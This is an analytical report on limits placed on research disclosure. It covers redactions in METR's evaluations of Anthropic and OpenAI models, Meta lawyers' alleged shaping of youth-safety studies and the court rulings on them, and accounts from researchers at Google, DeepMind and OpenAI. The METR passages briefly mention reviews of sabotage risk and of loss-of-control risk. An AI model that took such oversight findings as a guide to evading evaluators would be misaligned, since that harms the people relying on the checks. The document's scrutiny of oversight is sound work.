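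### What redaction removes

Some redactions have little effect on a report. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, Sato, a METR researcher, listed what METR had removed from its report: details of a checklist on which OpenAI had given assurances, some longer extracts from the model's written reasoning, and background on an interim report. Sato wrote that none of these removals affected METR's conclusions.

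METR has also checked redactions that Anthropic made in its own documents. In a March 2026 review of the company's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, METR (2026) counted five redactions, four of which Anthropic had justified as protecting intellectual property. METR considered that label appropriate, although one of the four passages was commercially sensitive rather than intellectual property. It also asked whether each redaction struck a reasonable balance with the public's interest in transparency, and whether any was material to its disagreements with Anthropic. This kind of check is useful even when the text stays hidden, because readers who can't see the text can't make these judgements themselves.

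The redactions were much more extensive in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

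Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a rival could learn from a detailed account of which methods speed up research. A company that only wanted to protect its lead would also give this reason. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Other experts might have reached a different conclusion, but they cannot see the evidence.

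Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to relying on private judgement of this kind. She argues that the field does not yet have settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control, and that it cannot develop standards if the evidence stays hidden. A financial auditor, by contrast, can issue a short verdict because other accountants know what tests the auditor applied.

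An outsider with a right to publish can correct a company's framing. Anthropic stated in its public risk report for August 2026 that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public wording was defensible but left out this uncertainty. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

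### The three fields compared

| Clause | Drug trials | 2020 election study | AI evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment | Almost universal where protocols described an agreement | Meta's researchers were co-authors | DeepMind commented on a draft; four companies saw METR's report a week early |
| Delay | Often for patents; Boots used a veto to delay Dong's paper by 27 months | No right to delay a paper because of its findings | OpenAI can request time before publication |
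| Redaction | Usually covers confidential business information | Limited to privacy and legal obligations | Can cover any non-public information at Anthropic; covers confidential information at OpenAI |
| Data ownership | Sponsor owned the data, could approve the manuscript, or both, in half of the Copenhagen protocols | Meta kept the raw data | Companies control access to models and records |
| Veto | Most US medical schools say they would refuse one | None over findings | None over METR's reports on Anthropic; Transluce cannot publish results on OpenAI's internal-only models |

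Vetoes have become less common in the published AI terms, but broad redaction rights and control over access remain, and these can be enough to prevent a convincing report. If an evaluator may publish any conclusion but little of its evidence, readers have to take the conclusion on trust, and a company that disagrees can say the evidence is weak.

### Power that companies do not use

In Kasenda and colleagues' sample, 393 protocols let the company review or disapprove the manuscript. Companies may have used that right to block some papers and to correct typing errors in others, and in many cases they may not have used it, so the 86% is not a rate of suppression.

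A veto can also affect what gets published without being used. Suppose the psychologist studying the chatbot has a strong result about sleep and a weaker one suggesting that some teenagers became more anxious. She knows that the company can withhold consent, and that she will need its data again next year. If she leaves out the anxiety result, the company approves the paper without changes. Anyone who later counts vetoes will find none, just as they would if the company had been willing to let her publish everything.

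METR has been unusually frank about this pressure. It explains in a note to its *Frontier Risk Report* that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that this affected how it designed the exercise and which redactions it resisted. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

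Dropping a weak and marginal claim is ordinary editing, and METR stands by its conclusions. Its other concessions are more worrying. Participants could leave silently any time before they approved the release of their non-public information. If a fifth company had joined, disliked what METR found and left, the published report would still have listed the same four companies. METR also removed some interesting supporting details at the companies' request. It did not note each removal because it considered the details too unimportant to its conclusions.

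METR has published criticism despite these pressures. In May, METR (2026) found that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from AI automating research was very low. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early warning threshold. In both reviews, METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. A review that concluded a model was too dangerous to use would be a harder test of whether METR can publish criticism under these pressures.

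Brundage and colleagues suggest standard terms of engagement, so that companies cannot shop around for a favourable auditor. They would let companies correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions, and they want evaluators to depend less on the companies they assess for money. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no payment for its assessments, though companies have provided access and free use of their models. METR has assessed models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement, since anyone can download those models. But evaluators still need a company's permission to examine an unreleased model or the records of how it was trained.

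## Court records and testimony about Meta's research

Unlike outside researchers, who can read the contract that limits what they publish, a company's own researchers rarely have such terms to negotiate, because the company owns their work from the start. Most public information about how Meta reviews its employees' research comes from leaked documents, testimony to Congress and lawsuits over harm to children.

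Lawyers' filings in these lawsuits contain only allegations. A judge's finding carries more authority, but it settles only the question before the court. In the Meta lawsuits, that question was often whether Meta could keep messages about lawyers' advice secret.

### Frances Haugen's disclosure and the review that followed

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave internal documents to the Wall Street Journal and Congress. Some described research on how teenagers felt about Instagram. At a later hearing, transcribed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Hidden Harms* (2026), Senator Richard Blumenthal recalled a finding that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three girls. Meta had objected in 2021 that this figure covered only girls who said they already had such issues, and that some of the research involved just 40 teenagers. Teenagers' opinions also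 cannot establish what Instagram caused. But the documents showed that Meta's staff had looked for harm and told colleagues what they found.

Meta then changed how it handled research on sensitive subjects. According to an internal FAQ, the company had to balance its "culture of openness" against the risks of "conducting and sharing research on sensitive topics and populations". Meta told the Washington Post that the changes were meant to make research accurate and get its findings into product decisions. Cayce Savage, who studied young people's use of Meta's virtual reality (VR) headsets, disputes this. In *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage* (2025), she wrote that research managers and a company lawyer told her the changes would protect researchers if their work leaked, and that the legal team said the aim was to "mitigate risk" to Meta. The quoted FAQ passage mentions risk but not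 accuracy, which fits her account better than Meta's, although it is only a fragment of the document.

At the hearing, Senator Ashley Moody described two ways Meta had reportedly suggested to limit the risk of sensitive research. Researchers could involve lawyers, so that attorney-client privilege would protect their communications, or write more vaguely and avoid words such as "illegal". Savage and a former colleague, Jason Sattizahn, confirmed this under oath. Meta says there is nothing controversial about lawyers explaining privilege to researchers.

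### What two researchers told the Senate

Sattizahn, a neuroscientist, worked at Meta from 2018 to 2024 and began studying the safety of its VR products in early 2022. He and Savage testified on September 9, 2025. They and four other current or former employees had also given Congress sworn declarations and thousands of pages of documents.

Most of the research described in the court records and testimony was for product teams and executives, and Meta may never have intended to publish it. The review therefore affected people inside the company first. If a lawyer removed a warning from a report, engineers who could have fixed the problem might not see the warning.

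Sattizahn called the system a "funnel of manipulation" in his *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025). Researchers on sensitive subjects had an assigned legal partner, who had to approve their plans, data and reports. Savage described similar control over her own projects:

| Stage | Sattizahn's account | Savage's account |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of question | Lawyers refused entire studies because the knowledge would be "risky" | Lawyers told her not to investigate what harms children experienced in VR |
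| Design | Lawyers had him remove survey questions about psychological harm | Lawyers edited survey questions and interview guides |
| Data collection | Contractors held data so that Meta could have it erased | Lawyers never let her study children under 13 directly |
| Analysis | Lawyers ruled out analyses that might make products look harmful | No specific example |
| Writing | Lawyers softened statements and removed findings | Lawyers removed information or made it less specific |
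| Circulation | Lawyers limited which colleagues could read reports | Lawyers limited which colleagues could read reports |

The witnesses made most of these charges in sworn testimony. A few details, including the restrictions on analysis, come from written answers they sent to senators after the hearing.

#### The questions Sattizahn removed

In Sattizahn's first VR studies, 44% of users reported some harm in the previous three weeks. This broad category included rudeness, reported by 39% of users, and physical sexual advances, reported by 14%. Among women, 47% said harm had caused them anxiety or stress, compared with 23% of men.

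He testified that lawyers then told him the survey could not run again unless he removed its questions about emotional and psychological harm. When he objected, one of them replied, "I know, this is ridiculous, but we have to do it," according to *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*. He also testified that lawyers told him dozens of times that they didn't want such data because an outside audit could reveal that Meta had known about the harms.

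If this is accurate, it is unusually direct evidence of non-pursuit, because the lawyers gave the reason themselves. He also says Meta told him to present the harm as an industry-wide problem without naming its own products, which would be framing.

#### "Nearly 180" studies

Fox News reported that Meta called the researchers' claims "nonsense" and said they were based on selectively leaked documents. The company said it had never imposed a blanket ban on research with young people. It also said that since the start of 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies related to its VR division, on issues including youth safety and well-being.

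Sattizahn replied that nobody had alleged a blanket ban, and that he and the other whistleblowers had done many of those studies themselves, under the restrictions they described. Savage added that Meta sometimes approved a study and then did not carry it out. The total shows that Meta did safety research in VR, which neither witness had denied, but it does not include the proposals that lawyers rejected or reflect the questions they removed from approved studies.

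#### Whether lawyers edited results

Meta told the Post that its lawyers only advise and never edit research results, and that research leaders decide which studies to pursue. Sattizahn says lawyers reviewed and edited the results in nearly every report he issued after Haugen's disclosure. He testified that a lawyer had opened a finished report with him and told him which slides and lines to remove. Meta deletes the underlying data within 90 days to protect participants, so a removed slide could have been the only remaining record of a finding.

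Both accounts could be literally true if the lawyers dictated changes and the researchers typed them. Whether the lawyers were only advising depends on what happened to researchers who refused. Sattizahn testified that lawyers threatened his and Savage's jobs and suggested that the two researchers wouldn't want to testify publicly if the research got out.

#### The interview in Germany

Meta resumed headset sales in Germany in late 2022, after a two-year ban over its handling of user data. Sattizahn's team visited a family there to ask how they used the headsets. During the interview, a son said that strangers had sexually propositioned his younger brother, who Sattizahn believes was eight or nine, and asked him for nude photographs. Sattizahn testified that Meta tried to stop the questioning, but the mother kept asking her son to continue. He said that Meta told the team afterwards to delete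 its notes and recordings.

Meta neither confirmed nor directly disputed these events. It told the Post that any deletion would have been meant to comply with American and European privacy law, which requires a company to delete information from children under 13 if it lacks verifiable parental consent. Sattizahn answered that the team had not interviewed the younger boy or collected anything that identified him, and that his mother had consented.

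European privacy law covers information about any identifiable person, whoever supplies it, so it may well have applied to a recording of a boy talking about his brother. Meta could then have had a legitimate reason to delete the recording if it doubted the mother's consent. But the law doesn't cover anonymous information, so the team could have kept a note that a child under ten had been propositioned on a Meta headset, without recording who or where. If Meta had the team delete that information too, privacy law does not explain the deletion.

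#### How far Savage's account supports his

Savage is not a fully independent witness, because she worked in the same division as Sattizahn and they made their disclosure together. But she described the same kinds of intervention in studies she ran herself. In *Statement of Cayce Savage* (2025), she wrote that an assigned lawyer checked that her reports would not create "risk" for Meta if they became public. The scrutiny increased so much that she doubts Meta would have let her issue her early 2022 reports in early 2023.

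She also conceded that Meta had no blanket ban on research with children and that it had added safety features after she left. Her account is weaker on how many children used the headsets. She testified that most of the users she met in VR were under 13, but she judged their ages by their voices.

Savage's most specific charge concerns Project Horton, a study of how to establish users' real ages. She testified that Meta's chief technology officer approved it with a budget of more than $1 million, and that the company then cancelled it without explanation. Meta told the Post that research leaders dropped the study because the company was already developing parental controls and asking users to confirm their birth dates. Savage replied that Meta had released the parental tools before it approved the study, so they could not have been a new reason to cancel it. She also said she had proposed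 the study because children often give false birth dates.

Both sides agree that Meta approved Project Horton but did not go ahead with it. Savage infers that Meta feared having to remove so many underage accounts that its usage figures would fall. She also infers that only Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, could have overruled the chief technology officer.

No one representing Meta questioned the two witnesses, and several of the senators were promoting a bill to regulate the company. Many of their questions were leading. The hearing also gave little reason to assume that other technology companies do the same. When Senator Adam Schiff asked whether the practice was common in the industry, Sattizahn, who had worked at Sony and knew people from Google, said it was "pure Meta".

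### Four documents in the District of Columbia

Meta had a chance to contest some of the evidence in court. The District of Columbia sued the company in October 2023 under a consumer protection law. The documents Meta handed over included four sets of messages between researchers about advice from its lawyers. In 2025, Meta demanded the messages back, claiming attorney-client privilege.

Judge Yvonne Williams read the documents privately and ruled on October 23, 2025. The documents dated from November 12, 2022 to July 7, 2023. When they were written, Meta was already a defendant in a California multidistrict litigation, a federal procedure that groups similar lawsuits under one judge.

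The Superior Court of the District of Columbia's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* describes four documents the researchers wrote. In the first two, they passed on lawyers' advice to remove parts of their research showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use those parts. The third concerned lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health, and the fourth a presentation for executives about teenagers' exposure to harmful content. Williams noted that the lawyers had explicitly advised researchers to "remove" and "block" research, among other changes.

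The District had also argued that Meta gave up its privilege through its public statements. In October 2021, Nick Clegg had denied that the company hid research it had commissioned. Williams rejected the argument because Clegg had not revealed any legal advice or spoken to gain an advantage in the lawsuit.

Williams instead applied the crime-fraud exception, which in the District can also cover other serious misconduct. She found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought and followed legal advice to obscure its potential liability, and she ordered it to produce the documents within seven days.

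Probable cause is a low standard, requiring only reasonable grounds for a belief. Williams wrote in a footnote that whether Meta had acted on its lawyers' advice to commit a crime, fraud or misconduct was not a question before her. Her order is a finding about privilege, and the researchers' messages are evidence of the advice as they understood it, but neither proves that Meta suppressed a result.

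Meta called the messages "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions" and said that nobody had deleted or destroyed research findings, according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*. In January 2026 Williams refused to reconsider her ruling and said Meta could not use "sleight of hand" to recharacterise the messages, Curley (2026) reported in *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs*.

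Business groups feared that her reasoning would affect ordinary legal advice. The *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), filed in support of Meta, pointed out that lawyers often warn employees about careless wording. If an employee with no legal training writes "this is negligence" in their notes, a plaintiff may later present that opinion as the company's. The Chamber argued that obscuring liability was far too vague a test for misconduct, because much legal advice makes a plaintiff's case harder to prove.

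That is a serious objection to Williams's wording, but it applies less well to the advice she described in the first two documents. That advice concerned research showing what Meta knew about teenagers, and removing the research would do more than correct an employee's legal terminology.

In July 2026, the District's appeals court denied Meta's petition for a writ of mandamus, an order that higher courts use only in exceptional cases to correct a lower court. According to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026), the court would have intervened only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" the conclusion that Meta had used legal advice to further a fraud. The judges left Williams's orders in place without having to decide whether they would have ruled the same way.

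### Why other courts disagreed

By then, judges in California had ruled for Meta on the same four documents. Magistrate Judge Peter Kang, who handled disputes over evidence in the multidistrict litigation, ruled on January 12, 2026 that the crime-fraud exception did not apply. *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (Berman, 2026) quotes his reasoning. Kang agreed that privilege would not protect a lawyer who advised spoliation, the destruction or improper alteration of evidence, but he found that Meta had kept the evidence.

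The first two documents concerned the wording of a proposal for a study called MYST. According to one of the messages, the researchers had "ultimately" not changed the wording, and Meta had produced seven versions of the study. The third recorded discussions with lawyers about redesigning MYST, but Kang found no instruction in it to alter evidence. In the fourth, Meta's counsel suggested several changes to the text of a slide deck. No one seriously disputed that the deck had changed, but Meta still had the earlier versions.

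Kang ordered Meta to hand over the earlier versions so that the plaintiffs could compare them with the later ones. He also allowed the plaintiffs to try again if the earlier versions did not exist.

His account of the slide deck is relevant to Meta's claim that its lawyers never edit results. It confirms that the lawyers suggested changes to a research presentation and that the presentation changed, but it doesn't show whether the changes affected a finding or only the phrasing around it.

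Kang attributed part of his disagreement with Williams to different legal rules. Federal courts in California require a party to show that the exception more likely than not applies, a higher standard than probable cause. Kang also had sworn statements in which Meta employees denied destroying evidence, while Williams had declined to consider such statements, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. Williams also thought it could be enough that lawyers had changed research to obscure Meta's liability, whereas Kang wanted to know whether the plaintiffs had lost any evidence.

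On January 15, a state court in Los Angeles took a position close to Kang's. It held that privilege covers a lawyer's advice about what research to do next, how to describe it and whether to make the findings public, as long as nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation. Meta's lawyers could therefore advise the company in confidence to avoid a line of research, frame it a certain way or suppress the findings.

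These rulings protect plaintiffs against the loss of existing documents, but they do little for people who need the research. If a lawyer persuades a researcher to drop a survey question about anxiety, the company can keep every draft of the questionnaire and still never collect the answers. Only someone who had sued and obtained the drafts could compare them and find the missing question.

In May 2026, Judge Kang rejected another attempt by state attorneys general to overcome Meta's privilege claims. He again ordered Meta to produce the original version of a slide deck but let it withhold the messages about its lawyers' advice, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026).

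In August, four states suing Meta wanted Sattizahn to testify at trial that the company's lawyers had pushed him to change his findings. Meta argued that privilege covered those conversations. Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers replied that she considered lawyers' comments on ongoing research to be business advice, which privilege does not protect, according to the Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026). Even if a lawyer's instruction to revise a report was privileged, a witness could still describe the original report's contents.

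Gonzalez Rogers's approach could expose more than the crime-fraud exception does, because a plaintiff would not have to show any wrongdoing. It would also have made the tobacco companies' practice of routing research through their lawyers less effective. But the states won only in part. She planned to decide each conversation separately and ruled that one disputed exhibit was entirely legal opinion. She also doubted whether Sattizahn's evidence about VR was relevant to a case about Facebook and Instagram.

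### Project Mercury

In November 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on a newly unsealed filing by school districts suing Meta and other social media companies. The filing described a completed study, Project Mercury, on which Meta scientists had worked with the survey company Nielsen in 2020. The study tested the effects of deactivating Facebook and Instagram. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison.

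The plaintiffs allege that Meta then called off further work and did not publish the result. Internally, the company blamed the "existing media narrative" about it. The filing also quotes a staff researcher who wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another employee worried that staying silent would look like tobacco companies withholding what they knew about cigarettes. The plaintiffs' lawyers selected these quotations from internal documents, and the claim that Meta buried the study because of its result remains an allegation.

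Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the company had stopped the study because its method was flawed. He said that people who believed Facebook was bad for them felt better when they stopped using it, and that this showed nothing about the platform's effect.

Experiments that ask people to leave Facebook can't use a placebo, as drug trials can, because participants always know whether they have left. Someone who has read for years that social media causes anxiety may expect to feel calmer without it, and report feeling calmer for that reason. Random assignment doesn't solve this problem, because only the group that leaves can expect a benefit from leaving.

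Independent researchers have found effects in the same direction, but the effects were small. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid a random group of American users to deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Their well-being improved by 0.09 standard deviations compared with people who kept using it. With an effect of that size, there is about a 52.5% chance that a random person who left would report higher well-being than a random person who stayed. The 2020 election collaboration between Meta and academics later found, in a much larger sample, that deactivation improved emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram.

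Those participants also knew which group they were in, so these experiments don't rule out Stone's explanation. *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), by Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin, avoids this problem by comparing American colleges that got Facebook at different times between 2004 and 2006. Students' mental health worsened after it arrived, at a time when they had heard little about social media being harmful. But Facebook was then a much simpler website for college students, so the result may not apply to later versions.

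Leaving Project Mercury unpublished was suppression, whatever Meta's motive. The company's objection to the method was reasonable, but it could have published the result with that caveat or designed a better test. However, Meta may have withheld this study while supporting another on nearly the same question. In the same year, as part of the election collaboration, it paid for a larger deactivation experiment and allowed academics to publish the emotional results, though the paper did not appear until 2025.

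### The 2026 verdicts and settlement

State courts delivered the first verdicts against social media companies in March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026) reports that verdicts in New Mexico and California held the companies liable for harm to young users. The California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent. A New Mexico court later ordered Meta to pay for a $567 million fund to reduce harm to young people.

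These judicial findings concern liability. Negligence means that a company took too little care, and a jury can find negligence without deciding whether the company's lawyers altered a report or why it cancelled a study. The California verdict therefore does not directly resolve most of Sattizahn's and Savage's allegations.

The federal trial in Oakland might have tested more of the evidence, but Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia on August 26, less than ten days after the trial began. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey had alleged that Meta misled the public about the risks of its platforms to teenagers. Before the trial, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion* left open whether Meta had to comply with the American children's privacy law, because the facts were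 in dispute.

Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. It agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion, of which $12 billion is guaranteed, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). Most of the rest depends on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept equivalent obligations. Meta also has to limit teenagers' access at night, hide the number of likes on their posts by default and distinguish children under 13 from older users with a specified accuracy. The last requirement partly overlaps with what Project Horton would have studied.

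The settlement leaves the disputes about research mostly unresolved. The District of Columbia was a party to it, so the District's lawsuit is unlikely to establish whether Meta acted on the advice in the four documents. The size of the payment is also poor evidence of what happened to any particular study, because companies settle to avoid the cost and uncertainty of a trial as well as to keep damaging facts from coming out.

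An independent auditor, whom Meta and a committee of attorneys general must both approve, will check whether the company makes the agreed changes. The auditor will have access to staff, raw data and internal documents, and can take concerns directly to the committee. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must produce a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding.

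This gives outsiders much better access than researchers normally get, but the public may see little of what the auditor learns. Jeff Allen, chief research officer of the nonprofit Integrity Institute, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. If an auditor finds that strangers can still easily contact children on Instagram, up to six attorneys general's offices may know while parents do not. Individuals and school districts are still suing Meta, and their cases could bring more of its research into court.

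## Insiders' accounts of review at AI companies

Court records like Meta's are scarce for AI companies. Most of what the public knows about how these companies review research comes from employees who spoke to journalists, usually anonymously, and from a few who publicly explained why they had left. In some cases a reporter also saw drafts or messages, but other accounts rely entirely on memory.

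### Google's "sensitive topics" review

In December 2020 Dave and Dastin of Reuters reported that Google had asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light in at least three papers. They had better evidence than most later reporters. They cited the internal web pages explaining the new "sensitive topics" review, saw a draft of one paper and had internal correspondence read to them. Margaret Mitchell, a senior scientist, spoke under her own name. She and three other staff researchers believed that Google was starting to interfere with crucial studies of possible harms.

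The three papers changed by different amounts. The one on recommendation systems changed the most, because its draft raised concerns such as disinformation and the final version described benefits instead. It was also published without credit to the Google researchers, for reasons Reuters could not establish. The paper on AI that repeats personal data and copyrighted text kept its main finding and lost only the passage on possible legal violations, which a lawyer could reconstruct from the rest. In the third paper, on understanding foreign languages, the authors softened a reference to mistakes by Google Translate, according to one source. The published version still said that they had used Google Translate and, in a separate sentence, that they had to "review and fix inaccurate translations", so an attentive reader could connect the two.

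All three papers came out, so these are cases of review affecting framing. But the process was hard on researchers. A Google employee called the review of the personal-data paper a "long-haul", with more than 100 email exchanges between authors and reviewers. A researcher who has been through that may pick a less sensitive subject next time, and there would be no record of why.

Google declined to comment on the Reuters story. Jeff Dean, the senior vice president in charge of research, said Google's scientists had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year. His figure, like Meta's count of nearly 180 studies, shows that the work existed but not what reviewers had removed from it.

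#### Timnit Gebru's paper

Timnit Gebru, who led Google's 12-person AI ethics team with Mitchell, left that month after a dispute over a paper later published as *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. She had written it with Google colleagues and academics, including the linguist Emily Bender. The paper was about large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, which learn to produce text from huge collections of writing. It argued that training ever larger models used a great deal of energy and that nobody could check such large collections for prejudice. It also warned that readers would mistake fluent text for evidence of understanding.

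Gebru says Google fired her after she questioned an order not to publish a paper. Google says she resigned and that it accepted her resignation. She had asked who reviewed the paper and on what grounds, and had said that if she didn't get answers, she would discuss a date for leaving.

Dean objected that the paper dwelled on possible harms without discussing efforts to address them, such as work on more efficient models. He also said the authors had given internal reviewers a day's notice instead of the required two weeks. Gebru's supporters at Google replied that many papers passed review at equally short notice.

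Referees in peer review often complain about missing references, but they would normally ask for them to be added. Google wanted the paper withdrawn or its employees' names removed, which is a much stronger remedy. If Google's reviewers also asked for optimistic papers to discuss the harms, Dean's objection applied an ordinary scientific standard, but outsiders would need the comments on many papers to find out.

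The paper appeared at a conference in March 2021. It reviewed other people's research and contained no Google data, so academics elsewhere could have made the same argument. The case is therefore a poor example of a company hiding something only it knew. Reuters could not determine whether the paper had gone through "sensitive topics" review, so it may not be an example of that policy either.

### Google DeepMind's rules in 2025

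The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that a six-month embargo at DeepMind covered "strategic" papers on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content). Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes parts of the report. One current researcher could not imagine DeepMind releasing "the transformer papers" today. Google researchers published the transformer, the design underlying most modern language models, in 2017, and OpenAI later built ChatGPT on it. The Financial Times did not identify a blocked paper that readers could look up.

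A company that keeps such a design secret to protect its lead over competitors slows science, but it does not hide a danger from users. Other claims in the report come closer to risk findings. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said that DeepMind had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models. Such work would be only embarrassing if it showed that Gemini, Google's main AI model, was worse than a rival at algebra, but it would be a risk finding if it showed that users could more easily talk Gemini into explaining how to make a weapon. The accounts don't make clear which kind of weakness the researchers meant.

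DeepMind reportedly also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, although a company normally gains from bad news about a rival. The Financial Times's source said DeepMind feared that publication would look like a hostile tit-for-tat. A person close to DeepMind told the newspaper that DeepMind did not block papers on security flaws, but published them after giving the affected company time to fix the flaws. If the first source is right, the public cannot count on competitors to expose each other's problems, since each could expect the other to retaliate.

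Even a purely commercial embargo can delay a risk finding. If a paper describes both a new training method and a safety problem that the method causes, a six-month embargo to protect the method also delays disclosure of the problem. By the time the paper is published, users may have moved to a newer model.

DeepMind said its updated policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that researchers at Zeki, which tracks the movement of AI staff, argued that the tighter rules may have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions for scientists. DeepMind's staff losses had grown at about the same time. But 25% of those who left in the previous 12 months went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI, and neither company publishes its most valuable methods. Better pay or a more promising employer could explain those moves equally well.

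### OpenAI's research on the effects of AI

Miles Brundage led OpenAI's "AGI readiness" team, which studied how well the company and the world were prepared for AI that could match people at most intellectual work. He left in October 2024 and explained why in a farewell post. He wrote that OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on all the topics he considered important. He thought some limits were reasonable in a company and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policy, but the limits had become too much for him.

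Brundage did not name a paper that OpenAI had blocked, and what he described could happen without anyone wanting to hide a risk. If five departments reviewed each paper and each independently approved 90% of the papers it saw, only 59% would get through all five. Fewer papers about the company's own risks would get through, because more departments would have a reason to object.

OpenAI then dissolved his team and moved its economists to the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. Fortune (2024), reporting these changes, recalled that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had criticised Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, for co-authoring an AI safety paper that implicitly criticised the company. The episode suggests how an employee might have expected Altman to react to a similar draft. It was not pre-publication review, because Toner worked at a university research centre and OpenAI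 had no right to approve the paper.

#### Tom Cunningham's departure

In December 2025 WIRED, citing four anonymous people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on AI's possible economic harms, such as job losses. At least two employees had left as a result, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. One was the economist Tom Cunningham, who left in September. In an internal farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and serving as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". WIRED's sources relayed the message, and Cunningham declined to comment.

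OpenAI had published uncomfortable economic research before. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), three of its researchers and an academic estimated that language models could affect at least a tenth of the work tasks of about 80% of American workers. Cunningham also co-wrote *How People Use ChatGPT*, published the month he left. His team could therefore publish, and the dispute was about which results the company welcomed. The accounts describe a growing reluctance but don't identify a finished study that outsiders could ask to see.

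OpenAI responded that it had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji, and that the team also studied where AI might cause disruption. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had addressed the complaint in an internal memo, which WIRED obtained. He wrote that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects. But he argued that because OpenAI was putting AI into the world as well as doing research, it should also "build the solutions" to the problems it raised.

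Kwon's memo is the strongest evidence in the case because OpenAI's leadership wrote it and a reporter had the text. It contains no instruction to withhold results, but a manager could read it either as a request to add a section on remedies or as a reason to hold back a paper that lacks one.

#### The projects Chris Lehane is said to have dropped

The second reading came up again in April 2026, in a New York Times essay by the journalist Jasmine Sun, republished as *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?*. As Saunders, in *AI Politics 13*, recounts, several anonymous sources told Sun that Chris Lehane had killed or sidelined five research projects. Lehane oversees OpenAI's relations with governments. The projects concerned:

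- AI's effects on the environment
- the gap between men's and women's use of ChatGPT
- the gap between its use in cities and in rural areas
- how ChatGPT steers users' decisions about their careers
- long-run economic forecasts

The sources said the company had a rule against releasing anything about a problem "until we have a solution for it". Lehane, who spoke on the record, put it differently: "We want to do applied physics, not theoretical physics."

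Lehane's distinction fits the economic forecasts best. Nobody can say much with confidence about the long-run effects of a technology that has been in wide use for three years. Even Saunders, who is very critical of OpenAI, concedes that economists could reasonably object to that project. But measuring how much electricity a chatbot uses, or how it answers a 19-year-old who asks about becoming a programmer, is applied research by any ordinary standard.

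The phrase "killed or sidelined" could cover several decisions. If OpenAI's researchers had finished the environmental study, withholding it was suppression. If Lehane rejected a two-page proposal because of what the research might find, that was non-pursuit. If he moved staff to more urgent work, it may have been neither. Saunders sometimes writes as if the company had results and hid them, but the account he relays does not show how far any of the projects had progressed.

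Not all five projects were likely to produce risk findings either. *How People Use ChatGPT* had already reported that by mid-2025 slightly more than half of the users whose names suggested a gender had typically feminine names, although men had dominated at first. So OpenAI was willing to publish on gender when the gap was closing. If a later study had found, for example, that men still used ChatGPT more for paid work, dropping it for that reason would be selective publication. Outsiders cannot tell whether this happened, because they don't know what the study found, if anything.

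A rule against publishing problems without solutions makes sense for some security flaws, but it works badly for job losses or electricity use. OpenAI cannot fix the labour market, and legislators, schools and others who might act need the evidence before they can design a response. Earlier that April, OpenAI itself had proposed extra public support that would start automatically when measures of job displacement crossed a threshold. The company has some of the best data for producing those measures.

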